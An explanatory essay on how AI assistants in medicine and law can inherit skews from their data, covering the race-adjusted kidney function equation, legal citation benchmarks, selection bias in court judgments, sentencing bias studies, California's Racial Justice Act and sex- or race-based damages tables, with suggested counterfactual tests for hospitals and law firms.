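The *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR) is how fast the kidneys filter blood. It is difficult to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from *creatinine*, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. A high level in the blood suggests poor kidney function, but muscular people also produce more creatinine. An estimated GFR below 60 that lasts for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, and lower values affect drug doses and access to a transplant.

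*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces the racial adjustment to the first widely used equation, published in 1999. Its developers justified including race by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. The article calls this an unsupported misconception and says the adjustment led doctors to overestimate Black patients' kidney function for decades. Later versions still included race, and the 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A 2021 version left race out, and US kidney organisations recommended it.

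For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.45 milligrams per decilitre, the two equations give:

| | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 65 | 59 |
| Not Black | 56 | 59 |

The old equation puts this man's result in the range for kidney disease only if he is not Black, but the new one gives the same result regardless of his race.

The task here is to predict the rate at which the patient's kidneys actually filter blood, and neither equation does this perfectly. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* applied both to a multi-ethnic European population. With the 2009 equation, participants of African Surinamese and Ghanaian origin had estimates 3 to 5 units higher than participants of non-African descent. With the 2021 equation, which omits race, their estimates were 9 to 10 units lower. If these groups'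 kidneys work equally well on average, the true values lie between the two equations' estimates. Direct measurements support this. The 2009 equation tends to slightly overestimate the rate for Black patients, while the 2021 equation slightly underestimates it for them and slightly overestimates it for others.

Williams (2025), in *Comment on "Kidney Function and Incident Stroke and Dementia"*, argues for the 2009 equation. Black participants in a US study whose kidney function estimates were above 60 under that equation but below 60 under the 2021 one developed dementia at a rate of 11.4 per 1,000 people a year. The rate was 5.6 among those above 60 on both equations and 23.3 among those below 60 on both. Williams concludes that the reclassification is unjustified because the reclassified people's dementia rate was closer to that of the group above 60 on both, and their stroke rate was as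 low as that group's.

This is weak evidence. The reclassified people are all close to the boundary, while the group below 60 on both equations includes people with much worse kidneys, so the reclassified people should look healthier under any equation. Dementia and stroke also have many causes other than kidney disease. A fairer comparison would check whether people of other races whose estimates are just under 60 fall ill at the same rate as the reclassified people.

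The better argument for dropping race is that it stood in for something doctors can measure more directly. *Cystatin C* is another substance in the blood that depends less on muscle, and equations that use it together with creatinine have existed since 2012. Race is also a crude category, since it groups a thin Black man with a muscular one. Lower estimates can bring Black patients an earlier diagnosis or transplant, but they can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug that the kidneys remove. When a decision is close to a threshold, a second test is more useful than debating which equation to use.

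An assistant's training data probably includes more than 20 years of text in which the racial adjustment was standard, so matching its frequencies favours an outdated answer. *Same child, different risk* reports that Omiye and colleagues found four major commercial models repeating debunked claims about race and medicine. Those were early models, and current ones may well use the 2021 equation when a doctor asks for the formula. The old adjustment could still appear in less obvious places, such as a drug dose the model works out in passing.

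Race should not affect the estimate under the 2021 equation, so a hospital can run a counterfactual test by giving the assistant the same age, sex and creatinine level for a Black patient and a white one. If the Black patient's estimate is about 16% higher, the assistant is using the 2009 equation, and if it is about 21% higher, probably an earlier one. The hospital should repeat the test with questions about doses and referrals, and check that the assistant's retrieval library contains no old laboratory handbooks. Estimates already in a patient's records may include a race adjustment, so the assistant should recalculate them from creatinine. If the assistant still applies the adjustment without saying so, that is a distortion, since the doctor will assume the figure comes from the current equation.

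### What US rules require

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), applies this to tools that help doctors decide on care. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

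The rule doesn't ban such inputs. It covers more than software, including paper triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. The National Law Review notes that the government's own example of reducing the risk is to replace the race-adjusted kidney equation or adopt a protocol for its use. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), hospitals don't have to identify every tool whose inputs measure race or sex only indirectly, so they don't have to look for the ambulance effect. The general ban on discrimination still applies to those tools. It is less clear how the duty applies to a language model, which has no separate field for race but reads it in the notes, so a cautious hospital would treat such an assistant as covered.

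Hospitals had to comply with section 92.210 by May 1, 2025. Shortly before then, the American College of Radiology warned that new policy priorities and a reorganisation had made future enforcement uncertain. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The notice of the decision in the Federal Register (2026) doesn't list section 92.210 among those parts and says the other provisions remain in force. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex.

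The law on unintended effects has become weaker. In July 2026, HHS removed liability for *disparate impact* from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. A policy has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change affects only Title VI, and the Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* describes Section 1557 as also covering disparate impact. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital might argue that the narrower reading applies there too. This matters for language models because their developers rarely intend the skews that researchers find.

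Hospitals may also get less information from developers. ONC, the federal office that certifies health software, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to drop its requirement for "model cards", which describe how an AI tool works and how its developers tested it. In *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, Vaidya (2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, while the proposal would have removed 34. A hospital that needs to know whether an assistant uses race or sex should require the developer to disclose this in the contract, and run its own tests before doctors rely on the answers.

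## Judging skews in legal assistants

The weight of a court ruling depends on which court issued it and where the new case is, whereas a medical trial is good evidence wherever it took place, as long as its patients resemble the current one. Rulings from the courts above a trial court are *binding*, so the trial court must follow them. Rulings from other courts are only *persuasive*, so a judge may adopt their reasoning or ignore it. Suppose the highest court of one state ruled last year that tenants can withhold rent over a broken boiler, and only three later rulings cite that decision. The highest court of another state ruled the opposite in 1998, and a thousand rulings cite it. For a tenant in the first state, the recent ruling settles the question, even though the older one is cited far more often.

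Citations can still signal authority, because judges cite the binding rulings they have to follow. A heavily cited case is therefore often important, but the citations don't make it binding. How often a case appears in a training corpus is an even weaker signal, because that count also includes mentions in news stories, student notes and rulings that cite the case only to reject it.

### Which cases models know

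*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways in which a model's legal answer can be unfaithful. It can contradict the prompt, for example by misdescribing an opinion the user has pasted in. It can also depart from the training corpus or misstate the law. Departing from the corpus is sometimes useful, since a lawyer may want a new argument, but misstating the law is not. If 900 passages state a rule and ten newer ones report that a court has overturned it, a model that repeats the rule is faithful to its corpus but wrong about the law. A company therefore can't defend a legal assistant by showing that it mirrors its data.

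To measure misstatements, Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 published cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts. They asked four models questions about the cases, such as who wrote an opinion or whether it affirmed the lower court's decision. GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. These models are obsolete, but the pattern of their errors is still informative. They made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court, more about appeals courts, and the most about district courts, where federal cases begin. Three of the four models made far fewer errors about roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, judged by each case's position in the network of citations. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models named a few justices too often. Llama 2, for example, favoured Joseph Story, a famous early nineteenth-century justice.

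Corpus frequency may explain this pattern, but the study did not count how often each case appears in the training data. That explanation also fits poorly with the fact that the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential of the appeals courts. The sample contained only published federal opinions, so the study doesn't measure how well models know state law, which governs most tenancies, divorces and car accidents.

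Newer models still can't recall citations reliably. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search. It turned 1,000 recent US court opinions into questions a lawyer might ask and checked whether each model could name the authorities the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of the model's citations that were correct with the share of the court's citations it found. On tasks that required naming cases, 20 of the 21 models gave a specific citation or case in more than 94% of their poor answers instead of admitting uncertainty. Telling the models to say when they were unsure reduced invented citations but did not produce more correct ones.

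A score of 6.8 can understate how much of the advice was sound, because the benchmark counted a real and relevant case as a miss if the court had not cited it. The standard prompt also discouraged models from admitting doubt by telling them to list citations directly. Models scored much better, between about 40 and 96, when they had to check a citation or case instead of recalling one. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 91 at checking whether a case was the right one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70, so that task may reward something other than knowledge of the law. The benchmark is strong evidence that a legal assistant needs a search tool, but it doesn't test whether models prefer famous cases.

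### Popularity in legal search

Once an assistant can search, the cases it cites depend partly on how the search tool ranks them. Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, measured how much popularity contributes to a good ranking. They gave search methods the facts of 3,231 judgments by the European Court of Human Rights and counted how many of the earlier cases cited in each judgment appeared in the first 1,000 results.

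| Ranking method | Cited cases found |
|---|---|
| Number of citations alone | 39% |
| Words shared with the facts | 62% |
| Shared words and number of citations | 71% |
| Shared words and what later judgments wrote when citing the case | 80% |

Citation counts helped, but the words courts used when citing a case helped about twice as much. The advantage was larger within the first 100 results, where the method using those words found 15 percentage points more of the cited cases than the method using citation counts. This makes sense because a later court's description of a case often states the point of law for which it matters.

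Citation counts did not help on a second dataset, of US federal opinions. When Liu and colleagues tuned the combination of shared words and citation counts, the best weight for the counts was zero. The difference may come from the queries. Each US query was a passage of legal argument with its main citation removed, so it already indicated the point of law. The European queries contained only facts, so a general clue such as popularity could be more useful.

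Both datasets treat the cases a court cited as the correct answers. If judges cite famous cases out of habit, a search tool that copies the habit gets a higher score. The 71% shows that popularity helps to predict what judges cite, but not that the popular cases were the best authorities. The study also found that tests on old cases can overstate how well a search tool works. A ruling from 2015 may have gained most of its citations since then, and a tool that uses them to answer a question from 2016 is using information that didn't exist yet. In the European data, 14.9% of the improvement from using the words of citing courts came from citations that were not known to predate the query. A law firm should limit any test on past cases to text that existed at the time.

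A citation in the user's question can also mislead a model. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that adding a real or invented citation to a claim raised the average error rate of all seven models they tested. Legal claims were the least affected, and the prestige of the cited publication made almost no difference. These results are mildly reassuring, although the experiment varied the prestige of journals, not courts.

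### When a much-cited case is the right choice

An assistant should look at a ruling's position before its popularity. In this invented example, a tenant's case is before a trial court in the first state:

| Ruling | Citations | How the assistant should use it |
|---|---|---|
| The state's highest court, last year | 3 | Cite it first, because it is binding |
| An appeals court in the same state, 1985, overruled last year | 400 | Don't rely on it |
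| Another state's highest court, 1998 | 1,000 | Mention it only if its reasoning helps |
| A trial court in the same state, with nearly identical facts | 0 | Cite it as an illustration |

Ranking these rulings by citations would put the binding one third and an overruled one second. New rulings rank low by this measure because people have had little time to cite them.

In other situations, an assistant has good reasons to favour a much-cited case. When several binding rulings state the same rule, the judge probably knows the leading one, and a brief that omits it may look careless. Frequent recent citations by courts in the same state are also evidence that the ruling is still good law. If no binding ruling exists, wide adoption elsewhere suggests that the reasoning will persuade another judge. Here the assistant should count only the rulings that followed the case, since a thousand citations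 could include 600 that rejected it. The models in *Citing Less Critically* tended to turn critical citations into supportive ones, so an assistant may need help to tell the two apart.

A law firm can test for a skew towards famous cases by asking the same question about two states whose laws differ. If the assistant cites the same cases both times, it is probably ignoring jurisdiction. The test doesn't work for questions of federal constitutional law, where a Supreme Court ruling binds every court in the country and should appear in both answers.

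### Predicting the value of a claim

A client may also ask how likely a claim is to succeed. A model's knowledge of this probably comes largely from published judgments, which omit settlements, dropped claims and unpublished rulings. These omissions can skew the model's estimate if the judgments aren't a random sample of all disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that they aren't, because the parties decide which disputes reach a court.

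Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model behind this argument. Each side estimates how far the defendant's conduct was from the legal limit, and each makes some error. The parties go to trial when no settlement would leave both of them better off, which happens if

*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*)/*J*

where *P*ₚ and *P*_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, *C* is the total cost of a trial, *S* is the total cost of settling, and *J* is the amount at stake. With $100,000 at stake, $30,000 in trial costs and $10,000 in settlement costs, the estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

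The parties' estimates are likely to differ this much only in close cases. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the conduct was exactly at the limit, and the defendant's estimate of the conduct is more favourable to the defence by one standard deviation of the error. The plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees 16%, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff instead thinks the conduct was two standard deviations on the safe side of the limit, the same disagreement about the facts produces estimates of about 2% and 0.1%, and the parties settle. Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, plaintiffs win closer to half of the remaining trials, regardless of the law or the overall quality of the claims.

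This last prediction assumes that both sides have equal amounts at stake. An insurer facing a thousand similar claims may pay generously to avoid a bad precedent and let only its strongest defences reach a judge, so plaintiffs would win fewer than half of the cases that do. According to Klerman and Lee, studies give only modest support to the 50% prediction, and most other models of litigation don't imply it. Chang reports stronger support for the Priest-Klein model from about half a million observations in Taiwan. Nearly every model supports the more basic claim that litigated disputes are not a random sample, and much evidence confirms it.

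A hypothetical example, which excludes legal costs, shows how this can affect a client. In each of two areas of law, people bring 1,000 claims for $100,000 each, and 100 of those claims reach judgment. Plaintiffs win 50 of the 100.

| | Area X | Area Y |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that settle for $85,000 | 800 | 100 |
| Claims that people drop for nothing | 100 | 800 |
| Claims that reach judgment | 100 | 100 |
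| Win rate among judgments | 50% | 50% |
| Average payment per claim | $73,000 | $13,500 |

An assistant that has read only the judgments would value the average claim in both areas at $50,000. In area X, a client might then accept an offer of $55,000 when similar claims settle for $85,000. In area Y, a client might spend money on a claim that most people would drop.

The formula for adjusting to a new base rate can't correct for this selection. It assumes that the winning claims that reach judgment resemble other winning claims, but the parties took these claims to court because they were close. The firm needs records of settled and dropped claims, such as its own closed files or an insurer's. Without them, the assistant should describe a win rate as the rate among published judgments, not as the client's chance of winning. A sharp fall in the win rate after a new ruling may still mean that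 the ruling made claims harder to win. Priest and Klein thought that nobody could infer anything about the law from win rates, but Klerman and Lee conclude that this is probably false.

### Matching past sentences

Criminal sentencing records may themselves be unfair. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces JudiFair, a dataset of 177,100 case descriptions built from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. It covers 65 characteristics, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers changed one characteristic at a time and asked 16 models for a sentence. They left out crimes for which Chinese law makes a characteristic relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

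Changing a characteristic altered the sentence more than 15% of the time on average, even with the temperature at zero. For 14 of the 15 models in the main test, more characteristics had a statistically significant effect than chance would explain. Many of the effects resembled those researchers had found in human decisions. When the defendant's sex mattered, the models generally treated women more leniently, and when household registration mattered, they tended to give people registered in rural areas longer sentences. But some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so not all of the bias can come from court records.

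Models whose sentences were closer to those given by real courts showed more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model which learns how courts sentence people also learns their biases. This is plausible, but the way they measured bias could also explain the result. They counted the characteristics that had a statistically significant effect, and random variation in a model's answers makes effects harder to detect. A model with more consistent answers could therefore have smaller errors and more significant effects without having larger biases. Models with less consistent answers did have fewer significant effects, which fits this explanation. Comparing the size of each effect in months would help distinguish the two explanations.

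None of the models was close to accurate. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so many of the models' sentences must have been far too long. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and current ones may do better.

A model that matched past prison sentences perfectly would suit some tasks and not others. Suppose that for the same offence and criminal record, courts have given group A an average of 24 months and group B an average of 30. A defence lawyer who wants to tell a client from group B what to expect needs the 30-month figure. But the model should not recommend 30 months to a judge if only group membership explains the difference.

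Removing the group from the case description doesn't give the right sentence either, because a model trained on these records without the group would learn the average over all defendants. That average depends on the size of each group, which has no bearing on what the offence deserves. It is 27 months if the groups are equally large, but 25.2 if 80% of defendants come from group A. Using the average would also raise group A's sentences, which may already have been correct. The records don't show whether 24 months, 30 months or some other sentence is fair, so the reference has to come from the statute, sentencing guidelines and a judgement about the seriousness of the offence. COMPAS has the same problem, because its scores are judged against arrest records that may be biased.

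### When a disparity can support a claim

US federal law makes it hard for a defendant to challenge a sentence with statistics. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court held that defendants must prove that the people who decided their own case intended to discriminate, and that statistical studies alone are not enough. California rejected this rule for its own courts in the Racial Justice Act of 2020. *Data, Disparities, and Discrimination* (Sutton, 2025) describes the Act as an attempt to reopen the courts to claims that *McCleskey* had blocked.

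According to *California's Racial Justice Act and Related Matters* (Committee on Revision of the Penal Code, 2025), defendants making a statistical claim under the Act must show that prosecutors charged them with a more serious offence, or that a court sentenced them more severely, than similarly situated people of other races in the same county. The difference must be "significant", but it need not be statistically significant, and defendants don't have to prove intent. In effect, the Act's reference frequency is how often comparable people of other races in that county receive the same charge or sentence.

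The hard part is deciding who is comparable. In one case from Contra Costa County, an expert testified that Black people were almost 44% more likely to face a serious gang charge instead of a lesser one, and the judge dismissed the serious charge. These invented figures produce the same 44%:

| Defendants who faced the serious charge | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| With an earlier conviction | 64 of 160 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
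| Without an earlier conviction | 8 of 40 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Total | 72 of 200 (36%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

The rate for Black defendants is 1.44 times the rate for white defendants, but the difference disappears once the comparison accounts for earlier convictions. That doesn't settle the claim, because biased policing could explain why more of the Black defendants have earlier convictions. The amended text in FDAP's *Impact of AB 256 Racial Justice Act for All on the RJA* (2022) requires courts to consider both race-neutral reasons and whether past bias contributed to the differences in the data. (FDAP is a project that supports appeal lawyers in California.) An assistant that reported only the 44% difference, or only the two equal rows, would leave out something the court must consider.

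Statistical claims under California's Racial Justice Act have rarely succeeded so far. By July 2025, the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code knew of only three that a trial court had decided on the merits. Courts rejected two of the three because they did not accept the experts' methods and wanted examples of people who had received different charges for similar conduct. CalMatters' *In a first, California Supreme Court reverses a death penalty* (2026) reports the first reversal of a death sentence under the Act, but the court reversed it because a prosecutor had compared the defendant to a dangerous animal. Later that year, the Death Penalty Information Center's *California Supreme Court Decisions on Racial Justice Act Claims Limit Relief* (2026) reported that recent California Supreme Court rulings had narrowed the Act.

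Statistics also support a separate constitutional argument. *AG Concludes Racial Bias in the Death Penalty Violates California Constitution* (Urell, 2026) reports that California's attorney general filed a brief on December 3, 2026 asking the court to find the death penalty unconstitutional as the state applies it. He relied on research in which the odds of a death sentence were two to nearly nine times higher when the victim was white. Odds ratios look larger than ratios of probabilities, so an assistant should not present one as the other. In the invented table, the Black defendants' rate is 1.44 times as high, but their odds are 1.69 times as high.

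Lawyers already use AI to prepare such evidence. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a tool that compares groups in 95,000 California prison records. An ordinary program calculates the statistics and GPT-5 mini only writes the report, which is sensible because language models often make mistakes in statistical calculations. In 30 test reports, human reviewers gave the model 0.80 out of 1 for explaining the uncertainty of the ratios but only 0.61 for explaining the limits of the sample size.

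The tool has two weaknesses. First, the prompt tells the model to attribute disparities to systemic factors and not to inherent criminal behaviour. It is reasonable to rule out inherent criminal behaviour, but the calculation doesn't establish that systemic factors are the cause, and an opposing lawyer will point that out. Second, the records cover only people who went to prison, and as with settlements, the missing cases are not a random sample. If judges imprison white defendants only for the worst robberies but imprison Black defendants for lesser ones too, white prisoners will have committed worse robberies on average. Equal sentences among prisoners could then hide harsher treatment of Black defendants.

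The Act also gives prosecutors a reason not to use an assistant that matches past charges. If an office followed one, its new records would probably show the same disparity as the old ones, and defendants could cite those records in a claim. Replying that nobody had intended the pattern would not help the office.

### Damages tables based on race or sex

When an injury prevents someone from working, a court estimates what the person would have earned. For adults with a steady job, the best starting point is their own salary. Children have no salary, so the forensic economists who make these estimates for courts often use average earnings, sometimes with separate tables for men and women or for different races. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) cites a survey of forensic economists in which 92% said they consider gender and nearly half said they consider race.

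In an invented example, an accident halves the future earning capacity of a girl and a boy, both aged eight. Earnings tables give averages of $70,000 a year for men and $56,000 for women. Over 40 working years, ignoring interest and wage growth, the boy's loss is 0.5 × 40 × $70,000 = $1.4 million and the girl's is $1.12 million, so she receives $280,000 less for the same injury.

The argument for separate tables is that damages should replace what the person has lost, and an accurate average for a narrower group is usually a better estimate than an average for everyone. If women continue to earn less, damages based on a shared table will on average be too high for girls and too low for boys. But today's averages may poorly predict the earnings of a child who will retire in 50 years. They also reflect past discrimination, so using them lets the person who caused the injury pay less because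 other people treated women or minorities unfairly. Separate tables also make it cheaper to injure some children than others. The California Legislature was particularly concerned about children of colour, who are more likely to live near polluting factories.

California therefore forbids the practice. Section 3361 of its Civil Code, which the bill added, states that damages for lost earnings or impaired earning capacity "shall not be reduced based on race, ethnicity, or gender". Engstrom and Rabin (2019), in *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race*, call the law the first of its kind. Like the Supreme Court in *Manhart*, the legislature could forbid the practice without denying that the averages were accurate.

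The section restricts group statistics only in estimates of lost earnings after a personal injury or wrongful death, so its wording doesn't bar using women's longer life expectancy to estimate future medical costs. It also doesn't specify which table to use instead. In the example, a combined table with equal numbers of men and women would give each child $1.26 million, and the men's table would give each $1.4 million. Either table treats the children alike, but a lawyer for the boy would argue for the men's table.

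An assistant's training data probably contains many expert reports that use separate tables by sex or race, so an assistant that matches its corpus could easily suggest one in California. A law firm can check for this by changing only the child's sex or race and comparing the estimates of lost earnings. In a California case, the estimates should be the same. If the firm is preparing for a trial in a state that allows separate tables and wants to predict what the other side's expert will say, a lower figure for the girl may be correct.
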